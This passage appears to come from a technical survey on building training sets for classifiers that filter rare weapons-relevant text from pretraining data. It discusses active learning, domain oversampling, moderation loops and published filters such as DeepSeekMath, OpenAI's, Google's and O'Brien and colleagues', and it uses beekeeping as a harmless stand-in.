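*D-CALM* (Hassan and Alikhani, 2023) spreads the labels across the pool instead. It divides the pool into ten clusters, measures the classifier's error rate in each on a separate set of labeled documents, and allocates the next batch of labels in proportion to those rates. For example, if there were two clusters with error rates of 20% and 1%, the first would get about 48 of 50 labels and the second about two. In experiments with BERT on eight text datasets, D-CALM beat plain uncertainty sampling in 32 of 40 comparisons.

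This would work badly for a rare class. If 1% of the pages in a cluster are hazardous and the classifier misses them all, its error rate is only 1%, so the cluster gets almost no labels. Hassan and Alikhani suggest using the false-negative rate (the share of positives the classifier misses) when missed positives matter more. That would be the right measure here, but the developer can calculate it only for a cluster with known positives, and a missed cluster has none.

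Another option is to decide in advance which kinds of positive examples the dataset should include. In *Implicitly abusive language*, Wiegand argues for collecting, one subtype at a time, abuse that contains no abusive words. This is more reliable than depending on a query strategy to find each kind, but it covers only the kinds somebody has listed.

### What a seed set of journal papers might miss

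None of these studies used weapons-relevant text, so they bear on it only by analogy. Suppose a developer's known positives are mostly journal papers, as O'Brien and colleagues' were, and the harmless stand-in is again the rearing of queen bees. The documents most likely to be missing are those that cover the same subject in a different form:

- forum threads, where hobbyists use everyday words for things that have technical names
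- lecture slides and notes, which leave out the explanations that a paper would spell out
- patents, which describe a method in legal language
- practical manuals, which give the steps without the scientific background
- documents in other languages, if the papers are all in English

The analogy is strongest for the forum threads, which, like hateful tweets without hate words, lack the vocabulary that is easiest for a classifier to learn. The analogy is weaker for lecture notes and patents, which share many technical terms with papers. The subgroups that Silcock and Löwe omitted differed in religion or news topic, not in the form of the text, so their results don't show how well a classifier generalizes from papers to slides.

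The football test suggests a different mistake. If the positives are journal papers and the negatives are ordinary web pages, the classifier may learn that abstracts and reference lists indicate danger. It would then flag harmless papers about bumblebees and miss a detailed forum post about queen rearing. Adding many harmless journal papers as negatives would counter this, just as harmless football tweets would have helped the abuse classifier. If most of the positives come from one publisher, the developer should also check that the classifier isn't relying on that publisher's page layout or copyright notice.

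It is hard to tell whether active learning would later find the kinds of documents missing from the seed set, as it did with sports articles, or mostly miss them, as it did with hate speech. Silcock and Löwe suggest that precision may explain the difference. The hypothetical filter's precision on the invented crawl was only 8%, close to the precision on hate speech. This suggests a result more like the one for hate speech, but two collections are limited evidence.

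A developer could find out more by repeating Silcock and Löwe's experiment with harmless text. The seed set would contain only journal papers about queen rearing, and the developer would measure recall separately on forum threads, slides, patents and manuals. The test sets should be much larger than Silcock and Löwe's. With 60 forum threads, a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 400 threads.

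## Working systems that sample suspect domains and retrain in rounds

Keyword and embedding searches find documents that resemble the known positives, but web pages are also related by where they are published. If a classifier trained on journal papers about rearing queen bees recognizes a few dozen pages on a beekeepers' forum, the forum probably has others that the classifier misses because their writers use "baby bees" instead of "larvae". Someone who looks through the rest of the forum will find these pages without guessing their wording.

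Domain oversampling means sampling more heavily from suspect domains, where a domain is all the pages that share a base address, such as one forum. Teams that collect harmless text for training have published the most detailed accounts of it. Companies that moderate content use similar rounds of sampling and retraining to find rare unsafe text.

### Hit rates, cutoffs and caps

The developer needs a crawl and a first classifier, which can be fairly poor.

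1. The classifier scores every page in the crawl and flags those above a threshold.
2. For each domain, a program calculates the hit rate, which is the number of flagged pages divided by the number of all pages.
3. The program selects the domains whose hit rate is above a cutoff, such as 10%.
4. From each selected domain, it draws at random up to a fixed number of flagged pages and up to the same number of unflagged ones.
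5. Experts or a judge label both groups.
6. The developer retrains the classifier on the larger labeled set and goes back to step 1.

Some of the unflagged pages are useful because they turn out to be positives that the classifier missed. The others are harmless but have the same layout and often the same vocabulary as the positives, so many of them are useful as hard negatives.

The fixed number in step 4 is the cap. Suppose the first classifier produces these counts for pages about rearing queens:

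| Domain (invented) | Pages in crawl | Flagged pages | Hit rate | In a random 1,000 flagged pages | With a cap of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeepers' forum | 200,000 | 30,000 | 15% | 976 | 200 |
| Breeders' association | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 20 | 200 |
| Site with lecture notes | 500 | 100 | 20% | 3 | 100 |
| Hobbyist's blog | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1 | 40 |
| General encyclopedia | 5,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.1% | not selected | not selected |

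Without a cap, 98% of the flagged pages in the sample come from the forum, and the classifier mostly learns what this forum looks like. With the cap, the forum's share falls to 37% and the sample includes all the lecture notes.

The cutoff also has a drawback. It excludes the encyclopedia, whose hit rate is far too low, even though the encyclopedia has more flagged pages than the three small sites combined. The developer has to find the encyclopedia's positives some other way.

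Small domains can pass the cutoff by accident. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, a harmless domain with ten pages has about a 10% chance of having at least one flagged page, and so a hit rate of 10% or more. Among a million such domains, about 96,000 would pass. Requiring at least three flagged pages would reduce this to about 110, if the errors are independent, but it would also exclude small domains with only one or two hazardous pages.

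### DeepSeekMath

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *DeepSeekMath* to collect mathematical web pages for training a language model. They drew them from Common Crawl, a public web archive that had 40 billion pages after they removed duplicates.

They used 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath, an existing collection of mathematical web text, as seed positives and 500,000 random pages from Common Crawl as negatives. With these they trained fastText, a very small classifier that scores a page by its words and short phrases. They then ranked the crawl by score and kept the top 40 billion tokens in the first round.

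Many mathematical pages were still missing, which they put down mainly to a lack of variety among the positives. They then used domains to find more:

1. They grouped the whole crawl by domain and calculated the share of each domain's pages that the first round had collected.
2. They counted a domain as mathematical if this share was over 10%. One example is mathoverflow.net, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians.
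3. People looked through these domains and marked the addresses that held mathematics, such as mathoverflow.net/questions.
4. The team added the uncollected pages under those addresses to the seed set and trained fastText again.

After four rounds, DeepSeekMath had collected 35.5 million math pages, or 120 billion tokens. These pages made up about 0.09% of the pool, close to the prevalence in the invented crawl. Collection stopped there because the third round had already found nearly 98% of what the fourth found.

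The overlap between successive rounds is a reasonable sign that another round would add little, but it doesn't show that the collection was complete. Shao and colleagues kept only the top-ranked pages and chose how many by training models on collections of different sizes, so the overlap shows that the ranking had settled. If every round's classifier gave low scores to some kind of mathematical page, each round would leave those pages out and the overlap would still be high.

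A weapons filter would also need more careful labels. One person's decision about an address could add thousands of positives, and nobody checked the pages individually. A few off-topic pages do little harm in a mathematics collection, but a site about dual-use science can easily have hazardous and harmless pages under the same address, so an expert or a judge would have to label each page. The team also describes no cap on the number of pages from one site.

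Their evidence that the method worked is indirect. A 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 23.8% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on their collection, and 11.5% after training on OpenWebMath. But their collection was nine times as large and included Chinese text. They didn't build a version without the domain step, so the comparison can't show how much that step contributed.

### Later pipelines use part of the method

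Some later teams kept the retraining and had a judge supply the labels. *MathCoder2* (2024) trained a first fastText classifier on 3 million mathematical pages and 8 million random ones, then a second on 2 million pages that a judge had marked as mathematical and 1 million it had marked as unrelated. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) did much the same in *MegaMath*. They had developed their first classifier on a single snapshot of Common Crawl and worried that this would reinforce biases, so they drew the second round's examples from all the snapshots.

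The approach doesn't suit every project. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) reports trying a lightweight classifier and finding little room for improvement, partly because mathematics makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, which makes it hard to label by hand.

Garg, Zahid and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scout*, kept the domain step but dropped the retraining. Their program crawls new pages instead of searching an archive:

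1. A language model divides mathematics into 405 subtopics and writes 4,816 search queries.
2. The program collects the top 50 results for each query, which after filtering leaves 21,937 sites.
3. It visits 10,000 of these sites, downloads up to 500 pages from each, and scores them with an existing classifier for educational mathematics.
4. It admits the sites where at least 10% of these pages pass, and downloads up to 50,000 pages from each.

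Only 1,146 sites qualified. Of the pages the program then collected and scored, 21.9% passed the classifier, compared with 0.31% of a random sample from a web archive. The same classifier chose the sites and counted the successes, so a kind of page it wrongly rejects would count against a site in step 4 and be missing from the results.

Garg and colleagues also tested how broadly to define a "domain". A university may have one address for its mathematics department and another for its sports teams, both under the same registered name. When the crawler could move from its starting address to others under the same name, 28.5% of pages at the starting address passed, compared with 1.33% at the others. A hit rate for the whole university could hide a department where nearly every page is relevant, so the developer should calculate hit rates separately for each full address.

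Two features of the survey in step 3 would be a problem for a hazard filter. First, it considers only sites that fill the 500-page quota, which excluded more than half of the sites visited and would exclude the hobbyist's blog in the example. Second, the pages a crawler reaches first pass more often than later ones. The pass rate was 39% for the first 500 pages but only about 15% after page 20,000, so a 500-page survey can overstate the hit rate of a large site. A developer who already has the whole crawl can avoid this by drawing pages at random from the site.

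The pipeline also needs a working classifier from the start, which a developer looking for a rare hazard doesn't have. Garg and colleagues suggest training one on the survey pages, but they haven't tried it.

### OpenAI's moderation loop

A company that moderates user text has a similar problem, but its pool is the messages it receives. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier for eight categories of unwanted text. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

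In each round, they drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored it with the latest classifier. They then chose texts for labeling in three ways at once:

- at random, so that part of the training data still resembled ordinary traffic
- at random from texts that scored above a threshold in some category
- by uncertainty sampling

Finally, they combined the three groups and weighted the texts by a recorded property, which they don't name. Each value of the property got a weight proportional to the square root of the number of texts with that value. If the property were the source website, a site with 10,000 texts would supply ten times as many as a site with 100, instead of 100 times as many. This acts as a soft cap on large sources, so the forum in the beekeeping example, which has 50 times as many flagged pages as the breeders' association, would supply about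 seven times as many.

Markov and colleagues tested the loop against random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 labeled examples from public data and ran for three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic and the team labeled about 2,000 of them. These are the shares of the chosen texts that fell into some of the categories:

| Category | Random selection | Active selection | Ratio |
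|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Any of the eight | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 |

If these shares cover all three rounds, random selection found about two hateful threats in 6,000 labels and active selection found about 40. Active selection also improved the classifier more than random selection did in every category, and the improvement was up to tenfold for rare categories. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision.

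This is the best evidence among these systems, but the improvement for the rarest categories is hard to interpret. The test set had about 5,500 texts from the same traffic. A random sample of that size would contain one or two hateful threats, too few to measure an improvement. The team doesn't say whether they added more. If they did, the scores don't measure precision on ordinary traffic. They also didn't test the three ways of choosing texts separately, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

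In a second experiment, labels from the target collection greatly improved a classifier. When trained on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 synthetic ones, it scored 0.086 on self-harm, where a perfect score is 1. Adding 60,000 labeled texts from OpenAI's own traffic raised the score to 0.621. A hazard classifier trained only on curated papers could improve similarly once the developer adds labeled pages from the crawl.

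The loop also needs checks on the labels. With so few positives, the agreement rate between labelers and auditors revealed little, so for each category the auditors reviewed 10 texts labeled as unwanted and 10 that the classifier scored above 50%, and calculated F1 on those. To find other mistakes, the team split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other. They audited a sample of the texts where classifier and label disagreed, and relabeled all of the disputed texts if more than 30% of the labels in the sample were wrong.

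### Google's ads-safety curation

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a Google Ads method that uses a few hundred labeled texts in total, whereas OpenAI labeled thousands per round. The method finds ads that break Google's policies, such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of the ads.

1. A language model with a written definition labels a large number of ads as clickbait or harmless.
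2. A program groups the ads labeled clickbait into clusters, and does the same separately for the harmless ones.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a harmless one, the program finds pairs of ads that are very close together but have different labels.
4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, the program favors the pairs that cover more of the space.
5. The team randomly divides the expert labels into a training set and a test set, and fine-tunes the model on the first.
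6. The new model relabels the ads, and the process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang don't assume that every ad has a correct label, because even experts disagree about some. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of ads on which two labelers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each marks 5% of ads as clickbait, they would agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of ads. If they agree on 96%, κ is 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

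They tested two versions of Google's Gemini Nano on an easier task and a harder one. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowd-worker labels, around 5% of them positive. The expert-labeled sets were about 40% positive.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 6 | 5 |
| Expert-labeled ads for training | about 400 | about 250 |
| Expert-labeled ads for testing | about 250 | about 150 |
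| κ, experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| κ, crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| κ, 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| κ, same model, curated expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| κ, 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| κ, same model, curated expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The smaller model did as well with a few hundred expert labels as with 100,000 crowd labels. The larger model did clearly better with the expert labels, but it always agreed with the experts much less than they agreed with each other.

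These gains come from two changes made at once, since the curated sets had both better-chosen ads and better labels. The crowd's labels were poor, especially on the harder task. Krause and Chang say that labels need a kappa above about 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably. The test ads came from the same selection process as the training ads, so the scores measure performance on confusing ads near the boundary, not on ordinary traffic. The test sets are also small, so a kappa of 0.38 on 150 ads has a margin of error of about 0.15.

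The method also has the blind spot that Dasgupta described. If the first model labels every hazardous forum post harmless, no cluster labeled hazardous will overlap with theirs, and the experts will never see the posts. Krause and Chang note that the first model misses many positives. A developer could add a small random sample to each round, as OpenAI did, though this would rarely find a subgroup as scarce as lecture notes in the invented crawl.

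### Comparisons that nobody ran

Of these teams, only OpenAI's trained the same classifier on selected examples and on random ones. Google could have run a similar control by having its experts label a few hundred ads, drawn at random from those the first model had marked as clickbait and those it had marked as harmless. For *DeepSeekMath*, the control would be a second classifier trained on the same number of extra positives, chosen without regard to domain. Both teams were trying to build a product, which didn't require these experiments.

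The developers also chose which figures to publish. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title of Google's paper refers to production systems with larger models, and Krause and Chang give no table for those. In the experiments they do describe, the training set shrank from 100,000 examples to between 250 and 450, a factor of about 220 to 400. OpenAI couldn't release its test set of user traffic for privacy and legal reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Companies would also be less likely to write about a loop that failed, so published systems probably make these methods look more dependable than they are.

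### When a classifier learns the site

Sampling heavily from a few domains can teach the classifier to recognize those domains. If every training page from the breeders' association is a positive, the classifier can label them all correctly by detecting the association's copyright line. Similarly, an abuse classifier could do well by recognizing a few prolific authors.

Testers found that OpenAI's classifier had learned a shortcut of this kind. It gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of short tweets. The team found other shortcuts with a program that removed words from a training example as long as the classifier's score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining text was unsafe wording. The rest included punctuation marks and long passages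 that the classifier seemed to have memorized.

Once the training set also contains 200 harmless pages from the breeders' association, about membership fees and annual dinners, the copyright line no longer predicts the label. Some of these pages should go into the test set instead, to check whether the classifier still uses that shortcut.

Held-out domains test the opposite mistake. The developer puts every page from, say, a fifth of the domains into the test set and trains only on the others. If the developer splits the pages at random instead, nearly every site in the test set will also be in the training set, and a classifier that has memorized sites will look excellent. Two classifiers might compare like this:

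| Pages in the test set (invented results) | Flagged by a classifier that learned the subject | Flagged by a classifier that learned the sites |
|---|---|---|
| Positives from training domains | 90% | 95% |
| Harmless pages from training domains | 2% | 60% |
| Positives from held-out domains | 85% | 20% |

A test that used only the first row would favor the wrong classifier.

The *MegaMath* classifiers scored an F1 above 90% on 20,000 pages like those in the training set, but averaged 81.8% on mathematical text from sources that the training set did not represent (arXiv papers, the question-and-answer network StackExchange, Wikipedia and textbooks). Changes to the text processing and the training examples raised the average to 98.8%. But Zhou and colleagues checked their results on this test while adjusting the classifier, so the 98.8% is probably somewhat too high. Developers can get a less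 biased estimate by holding back a group of domains until the classifier is final.

*Organize the Web* (2025) found that giving a topic classifier the page address along with the text helped slightly. In a hazard filter, the address would make it even easier for the classifier to memorize sites instead of learning from the text, so the developer should at least test the classifier without the address.

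Markov and colleagues also tried to remove differences of style during training. A second network predicts from the classifier's embeddings whether a text comes from public datasets or from OpenAI's traffic, and the classifier learns to produce embeddings that don't reveal the source. When only public examples were labeled, this raised the score for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the team had 60,000 labeled texts from its own traffic, the gain was tiny, and the score for hateful content fell from 0.843 to 0.818. The technique is therefore most useful before the developer has labeled many pages from the crawl.

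Holding out whole domains can still fail if the same text appears on several of them, so the developer should remove duplicates before splitting. Forums that run on the same software also share a layout, and a classifier that has learned it from one forum will do well on another. To test for this, the developer would have to hold out every forum on that software.

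## How published weapons-knowledge filters built their training sets

Three teams have described how they built classifiers to remove weapons knowledge, or a stand-in for it, from pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dual-use biology and document nearly every step. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic targeted real weapons knowledge but give much less detail about their data. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in, which is so common on the web that they hardly had to search for it.

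### From 24,453 papers to 6,178 terms

O'Brien and colleagues took their first positives from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, so they didn't have to find these in a crawl. WMDP-Bio's makers also collected 24,453 papers on the same topics, including papers they had used to write the questions. They collected another 66,360 papers on general biology.

This saved a lot of searching, but the harmless set contains few hard negatives because WMDP used keywords to exclude general biology papers that touched on the topics of its questions. In the beekeeping example, this would be like removing every page that mentions queens from the harmless set. A classifier trained on the result could learn to flag any page with the word "queen".

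The team built its blocklist from the papers in four steps:

1. They divided the papers into training, validation and test sets, with 15,231 proxy papers in the training set.
2. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, to list the scientific terms in each training paper that were unlikely to appear in general text.
3. They prompted Llama again to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own.
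4. They kept a term only if proxy papers made up at least 40% of the papers in which it occurred.

This left 6,178 terms. The main text says Llama extracted them from all 24,453 papers, but the more detailed appendix says it used only the 15,231 training papers. If the main text were right, some of the terms would have come from the same test papers they were used to catch, making the test too easy.

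The 40% rule is a fairly weak test. The full collection has about 2.7 general biology papers for every proxy paper, so a term equally common in both would have 27% of its occurrences in proxy papers. If the training set has the same proportions, a term needs to be only about 1.8 times as common in proxy papers as in general ones to pass. The team tried several cutoffs on the validation set before choosing 40%.

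The paper also defines the ratio in a way that could mean 40 proxy papers for every 100 general ones. On that reading, the rule would exclude very little, because a term unrelated to the topic would have about 37.

The blocklist flagged a document if it contained two or more of the terms. (One sentence in the paper gives the threshold as "more than two", but the rest of the description gives it as two or more.) It flagged 8.42% of the crawl, or about 34.5 million documents. The team then drew the crawl pages it wanted labeled from these flagged documents, so the blocklist also served as a targeted sampling method.

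### Labels for 75,000 flagged pages

O'Brien and colleagues recognized that a classifier trained only on papers might fail on other kinds of text, so they added rewritten papers, texts on other subjects and real web pages to the training data.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote every proxy paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, and did the same for a sample of the general biology papers. The team kept all versions of a paper in the same set so the classifier couldn't be tested on a rewrite of a paper it had trained on.

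The texts on other subjects covered cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law, and the team used them all as negatives.

For the web pages, the team adjusted a prompt for Llama 3.3 70B until it did well on the validation set, then used it to judge about 75,000 crawl pages that the blocklist had flagged. The final training set looked like this:

| Source | Proxy | Not proxy | Share that are proxy |
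|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers and texts on other subjects | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewritten papers | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Crawl pages labeled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

The total of 198,184 documents is large, but less than 10% of the positives are real web pages. Another 68% are rewrites, which change a paper's form without adding knowledge and probably keep most of its technical vocabulary. A model's version of a lecture is at best a rough substitute for a lecturer's own notes, and it resembles a hobbyist's forum post even less.

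The classifier could also learn to treat the smaller model's writing style as a sign that a document is proxy, because 71% of the rewrites are positives. Rewriting equal numbers of harmless and proxy papers would have removed this clue.

The 53,051 web pages labeled "not proxy" are probably the most valuable negatives. They all contain blocklist terms, so they are the hard negatives that the paper collection lacks. The training set contains no unflagged crawl pages, such as recipes and timetables. This omission matters less than it did in the Quora experiment, because the classifier only scores pages that the blocklist has already flagged. A developer who ran the same classifier on a whole crawl would be using it on pages unlike any in its training set.

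Making the training set took more computation than using the classifier:

| Step | Operations | Share of the filter's total |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting papers | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Distilling Llama's judgments | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Scoring flagged documents | 7.70 × 10¹⁹ | 29% |

If the second row is the compute used to judge the 75,000 pages, judging all 34.5 million flagged pages would have taken about 2 × 10²² operations, or 65% of the compute used to train the language model. Judging a sample was the only practical choice, even though the blocklist had already excluded more than nine tenths of the crawl.

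### How common proxy documents are

The Llama labels allow an estimate of prevalence, which the paper doesn't calculate. Across the training, validation and test sets, Llama judged 74,865 flagged pages and marked 8,538 of them as proxy, which is 11.4%. Multiplying by the share of the crawl that the blocklist flagged gives

0.114 × 0.0842 = 0.0096

About 0.96% of the crawl, or 3.9 million documents, would therefore be both flagged and proxy. This is close to the 0.94% that the two-stage filter removed when the classifier's threshold was 0.5.

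The calculation assumes that the 74,865 pages are a random sample of the flagged ones, which the paper doesn't state. If they are, sampling error would shift the estimate by only about 0.02 percentage points. Llama's labeling errors could shift it much more. If Llama caught every proxy page but also marked 5% of the harmless flagged pages as proxy pages, the true share among flagged pages would be 6.7%, and the estimate for the crawl would fall to 0.57%.

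The match with 0.94% shows only that the small model marks about as many pages as the large one. Both could be wrong in the same way, because the small model learned from Llama's labels.

The close match between the two figures is still a little surprising, since a third of the training set is positive and such enrichment usually inflates scores. They probably match because only 11% of the web pages in the training set are positive, about the same share as among flagged pages in general. A classifier that can tell web pages from papers could learn the right rate for web pages. Developers whose labeled web pages have a different share of positives from the crawl would have to correct the scores.

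The team preferred a threshold of 0.0105 because they wanted to err on the side of removing too much. It removed about 5% of the annealing data, the 50 billion tokens used in the last stage of training. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 2.02% of the annealing documents, which contain more science than the crawl. That was about twice the share it removed from the crawl.

At a prevalence near 1%, ten times that of the invented crawl, labeling 74,865 random pages would have found about 720 positives. Labeling the same number of pages flagged by the blocklist found 8,538, so a flagged page was about 12 times as likely to be positive as a random one.

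### What the blocklist's recall of 98.21% measures

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets. The first contained 9,782 positives, all original or rewritten papers, and the blocklist caught 98.02% of them. The second added 1,027 crawl pages that Llama had marked as proxy, and recall rose to 98.21%. They conclude that the filter probably removes the vast majority of proxy documents.

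The second figure can be reproduced by assuming that the blocklist caught every one of the added pages:

(0.9802 × 9,782 + 1,027) / 10,809 = 0.9821

The blocklist had to catch every harmful crawl page, because the team only gave Llama pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The false positives are consistent with this. The reported precision of 44.02% implies about 13,500 false positives in the second set, roughly 6,640 more than in the first, which nearly matches the 6,637 additional harmless pages in the second set. The crawl pages therefore add no information about recall, although they show that the blocklist flags many harmless pages.

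If the terms came only from training papers, the 98.02% shows that the blocklist catches papers outside the training set and model-written versions of them. Three quarters of these positives are model rewrites, though, and nobody tested pages where people had put the material in everyday words.

Recall on the whole crawl depends on how many proxy documents are among the 375 million pages that the blocklist didn't flag. If 3.9 million flagged pages are proxy, the possibilities include:

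| Share of unflagged pages that are proxy | Proxy documents missed | Blocklist recall on the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 38,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | about 3.75 million | 51% |

The last row seems unlikely, since only one in nine flagged pages is proxy and the share among unflagged pages should be much lower. The other two are plausible, and O'Brien and colleagues report no labels that could show which is right. To find out, they would have had to label a random sample of unflagged pages.

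The blocklist's high recall came with many false positives. Its published precision of 58.28% on the first set implies that it flagged about 6,860 of the 12,884 harmless documents, more than half, in a test made mostly of biology papers. The team accepted this because the classifier was supposed to correct these errors.

### Did the classifier's training set make a difference?

A filter's effect on the language model is a more direct test than its precision or recall. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on text filtered by the blocklist alone and others on text filtered in two stages, then tested all of them on WMDP-Bio questions in two forms. In the first, the model chose from four listed answers, and the team left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In the second, called cloze, the model didn't see the list, and the team checked which answer was most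 likely under the model. Guessing scores 25% on both.

| Filter for both stages of training | Listed answers | Cloze | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

The classifier returned many flagged documents to the model's training data. The model learned hardly any more about the proxy topics and did slightly better on general tests. The classifier's own training set was therefore good enough to make it useful, at least for the knowledge that the proxy questions test.

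The WMDP-Bio scores are less reassuring about the kinds of documents that the training set lacks. The positive examples include the papers that the test questions were based on, so the filter learned to remove text similar to those papers. If it missed forum posts on a topic that WMDP-Bio doesn't cover, the scores wouldn't change. The differences of about one point between the two filters could also be due to chance, since each row of results appears to describe a single trained model.

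For the "weak filter" model in the main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues applied the classifier only to the annealing data and filtered the other 500 billion tokens with the blocklist alone. None of the 11 models they tested in those experiments used the 0.5 threshold, which removed only 0.94% of the crawl. Such a model's score would have shown how much proxy knowledge remains when the classifier's decisions matter most. The peer-reviewed version, published at ICLR in 2026, has the same data tables and therefore the same gaps.

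### Anthropic's synthetic test

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of scoring documents for knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- **Fine-tuned classifier:** a small language model trained on labeled harmful and harmless text.
- **Prompted classifier:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful content. They tried two definitions.
- **Holdout loss, fine-tuned:** a "canary" model trained further on harmful documents. If the canary predicts a document's words much better than the original model does, the document probably resembles the harmful ones.
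- **Holdout loss, prompted:** the same comparison, but the canary only has harmful documents in its prompt.
- **fastText:** the kind of word-and-phrase classifier that DeepSeekMath used.
- **Named entities:** a search for the names of things that call for extra caution, scored by how densely they occur in the document.

The holdout-loss methods are interesting for a rare class because they need examples of harmful documents but no labeled harmless ones. If the target class were beekeeping pages, for example, a canary model trained on queen-rearing manuals would predict another manual well, but would predict a train timetable no better than before training. A canary trained only on manuals might also do no better on beekeeping forum posts, so the choice of examples still matters.

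To make the synthetic test documents, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A version of the same model without refusal training answered harmful questions from WMDP. The named-entity search was meant to catch only some kinds of harm, so the team left it out of this comparison.

The prompted classifier narrowly won this test but didn't keep its lead in the real filter, and adding the named-entity search to the fine-tuned classifier didn't consistently help. The difference between synthetic and real documents is one possible reason the prompted classifier failed. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a short prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labeled examples. If they are right, careful labeling is worth the effort even when a strong judge is available.

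The synthetic test was easier than filtering a crawl. Every document was an answer to an exam question, whereas a crawl also contains patents, news reports and long manuals with one relevant paragraph. The harmful and harmless answers came from different versions of the model, so a classifier could have learned a difference in their style. The highest-scoring judge was the model that had written the harmless documents, which might also have helped it.

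The team's other evidence of accuracy came from reading samples of the flagged pretraining documents, which they found to be correctly flagged. This checks precision, but reading only flagged documents can't reveal which kinds the classifier missed.

At the threshold they chose, 0.939, the fine-tuned classifier reduced the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gets 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

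(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The other tests showed no significant drop. The remaining two thirds could come from missed documents, from general science that the model could reason with, or from a threshold chosen to protect useful abilities. The post doesn't report recall on real documents, so it is hard to tell which matters most. It also doesn't give the size or sources of the fine-tuned classifier's training set.

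In 2025, Anthropic described a classifier it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect nuclear weapons queries in conversations. The agency could not share its classified material and Anthropic could not share its user data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts with no false positives, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. In real use, however, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East.

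The test gave little warning because it seems to have included too few benign prompts to reveal a low false-positive rate. A detection rate of 94.8%, an accuracy of 96.2% and no false positives together imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If there were 400 prompts, only about 108 were benign. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no false positives among them shows only that the rate is probably below about 3%. In traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is concerning, even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. Anthropic reports that the classifier still performed well overall and that a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, recognized the news discussions as harmless.

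### Rathi and Radford's medical documents

Rathi and Radford didn't need to find rare documents. About three quarters of their 128,000 labeled documents were "academic", with about 14,000 from each of seven sources: PubMed, the preprint servers bioRxiv, medRxiv, chemRxiv and arXiv, Project Gutenberg, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The other 32,000 came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

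Balancing the sources serves the same purpose as capping each domain, since PubMed alone could otherwise have supplied most of the medical text. The mix also includes natural hard negatives, because biology and chemistry preprints share vocabulary with medicine and the classifier has to learn the difference. But Rathi and Radford give no reason to think these proportions would suit another subject. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the 32,000 web pages would contain only about 32 positives if the team drew them at random.

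The document classifier, trained on Claude Sonnet 4's labels, reached an F1 of 0.922 on a validation set with the same mix and 0.941 on a test set of only web pages. The web-page result is encouraging, although the classifier and Claude Sonnet 4 could share mistakes.

They built a second classifier that labels single tokens, so that a filter can remove one medical sentence from a page about hydroponic farming and keep the rest. Its labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable theme. The procedure was:

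1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature in a 9-billion-parameter model.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which descriptions were medical. After removing features with unreliable descriptions, the team had 600.
3. A program marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly.
4. The program then extended each marked stretch to neighboring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active.

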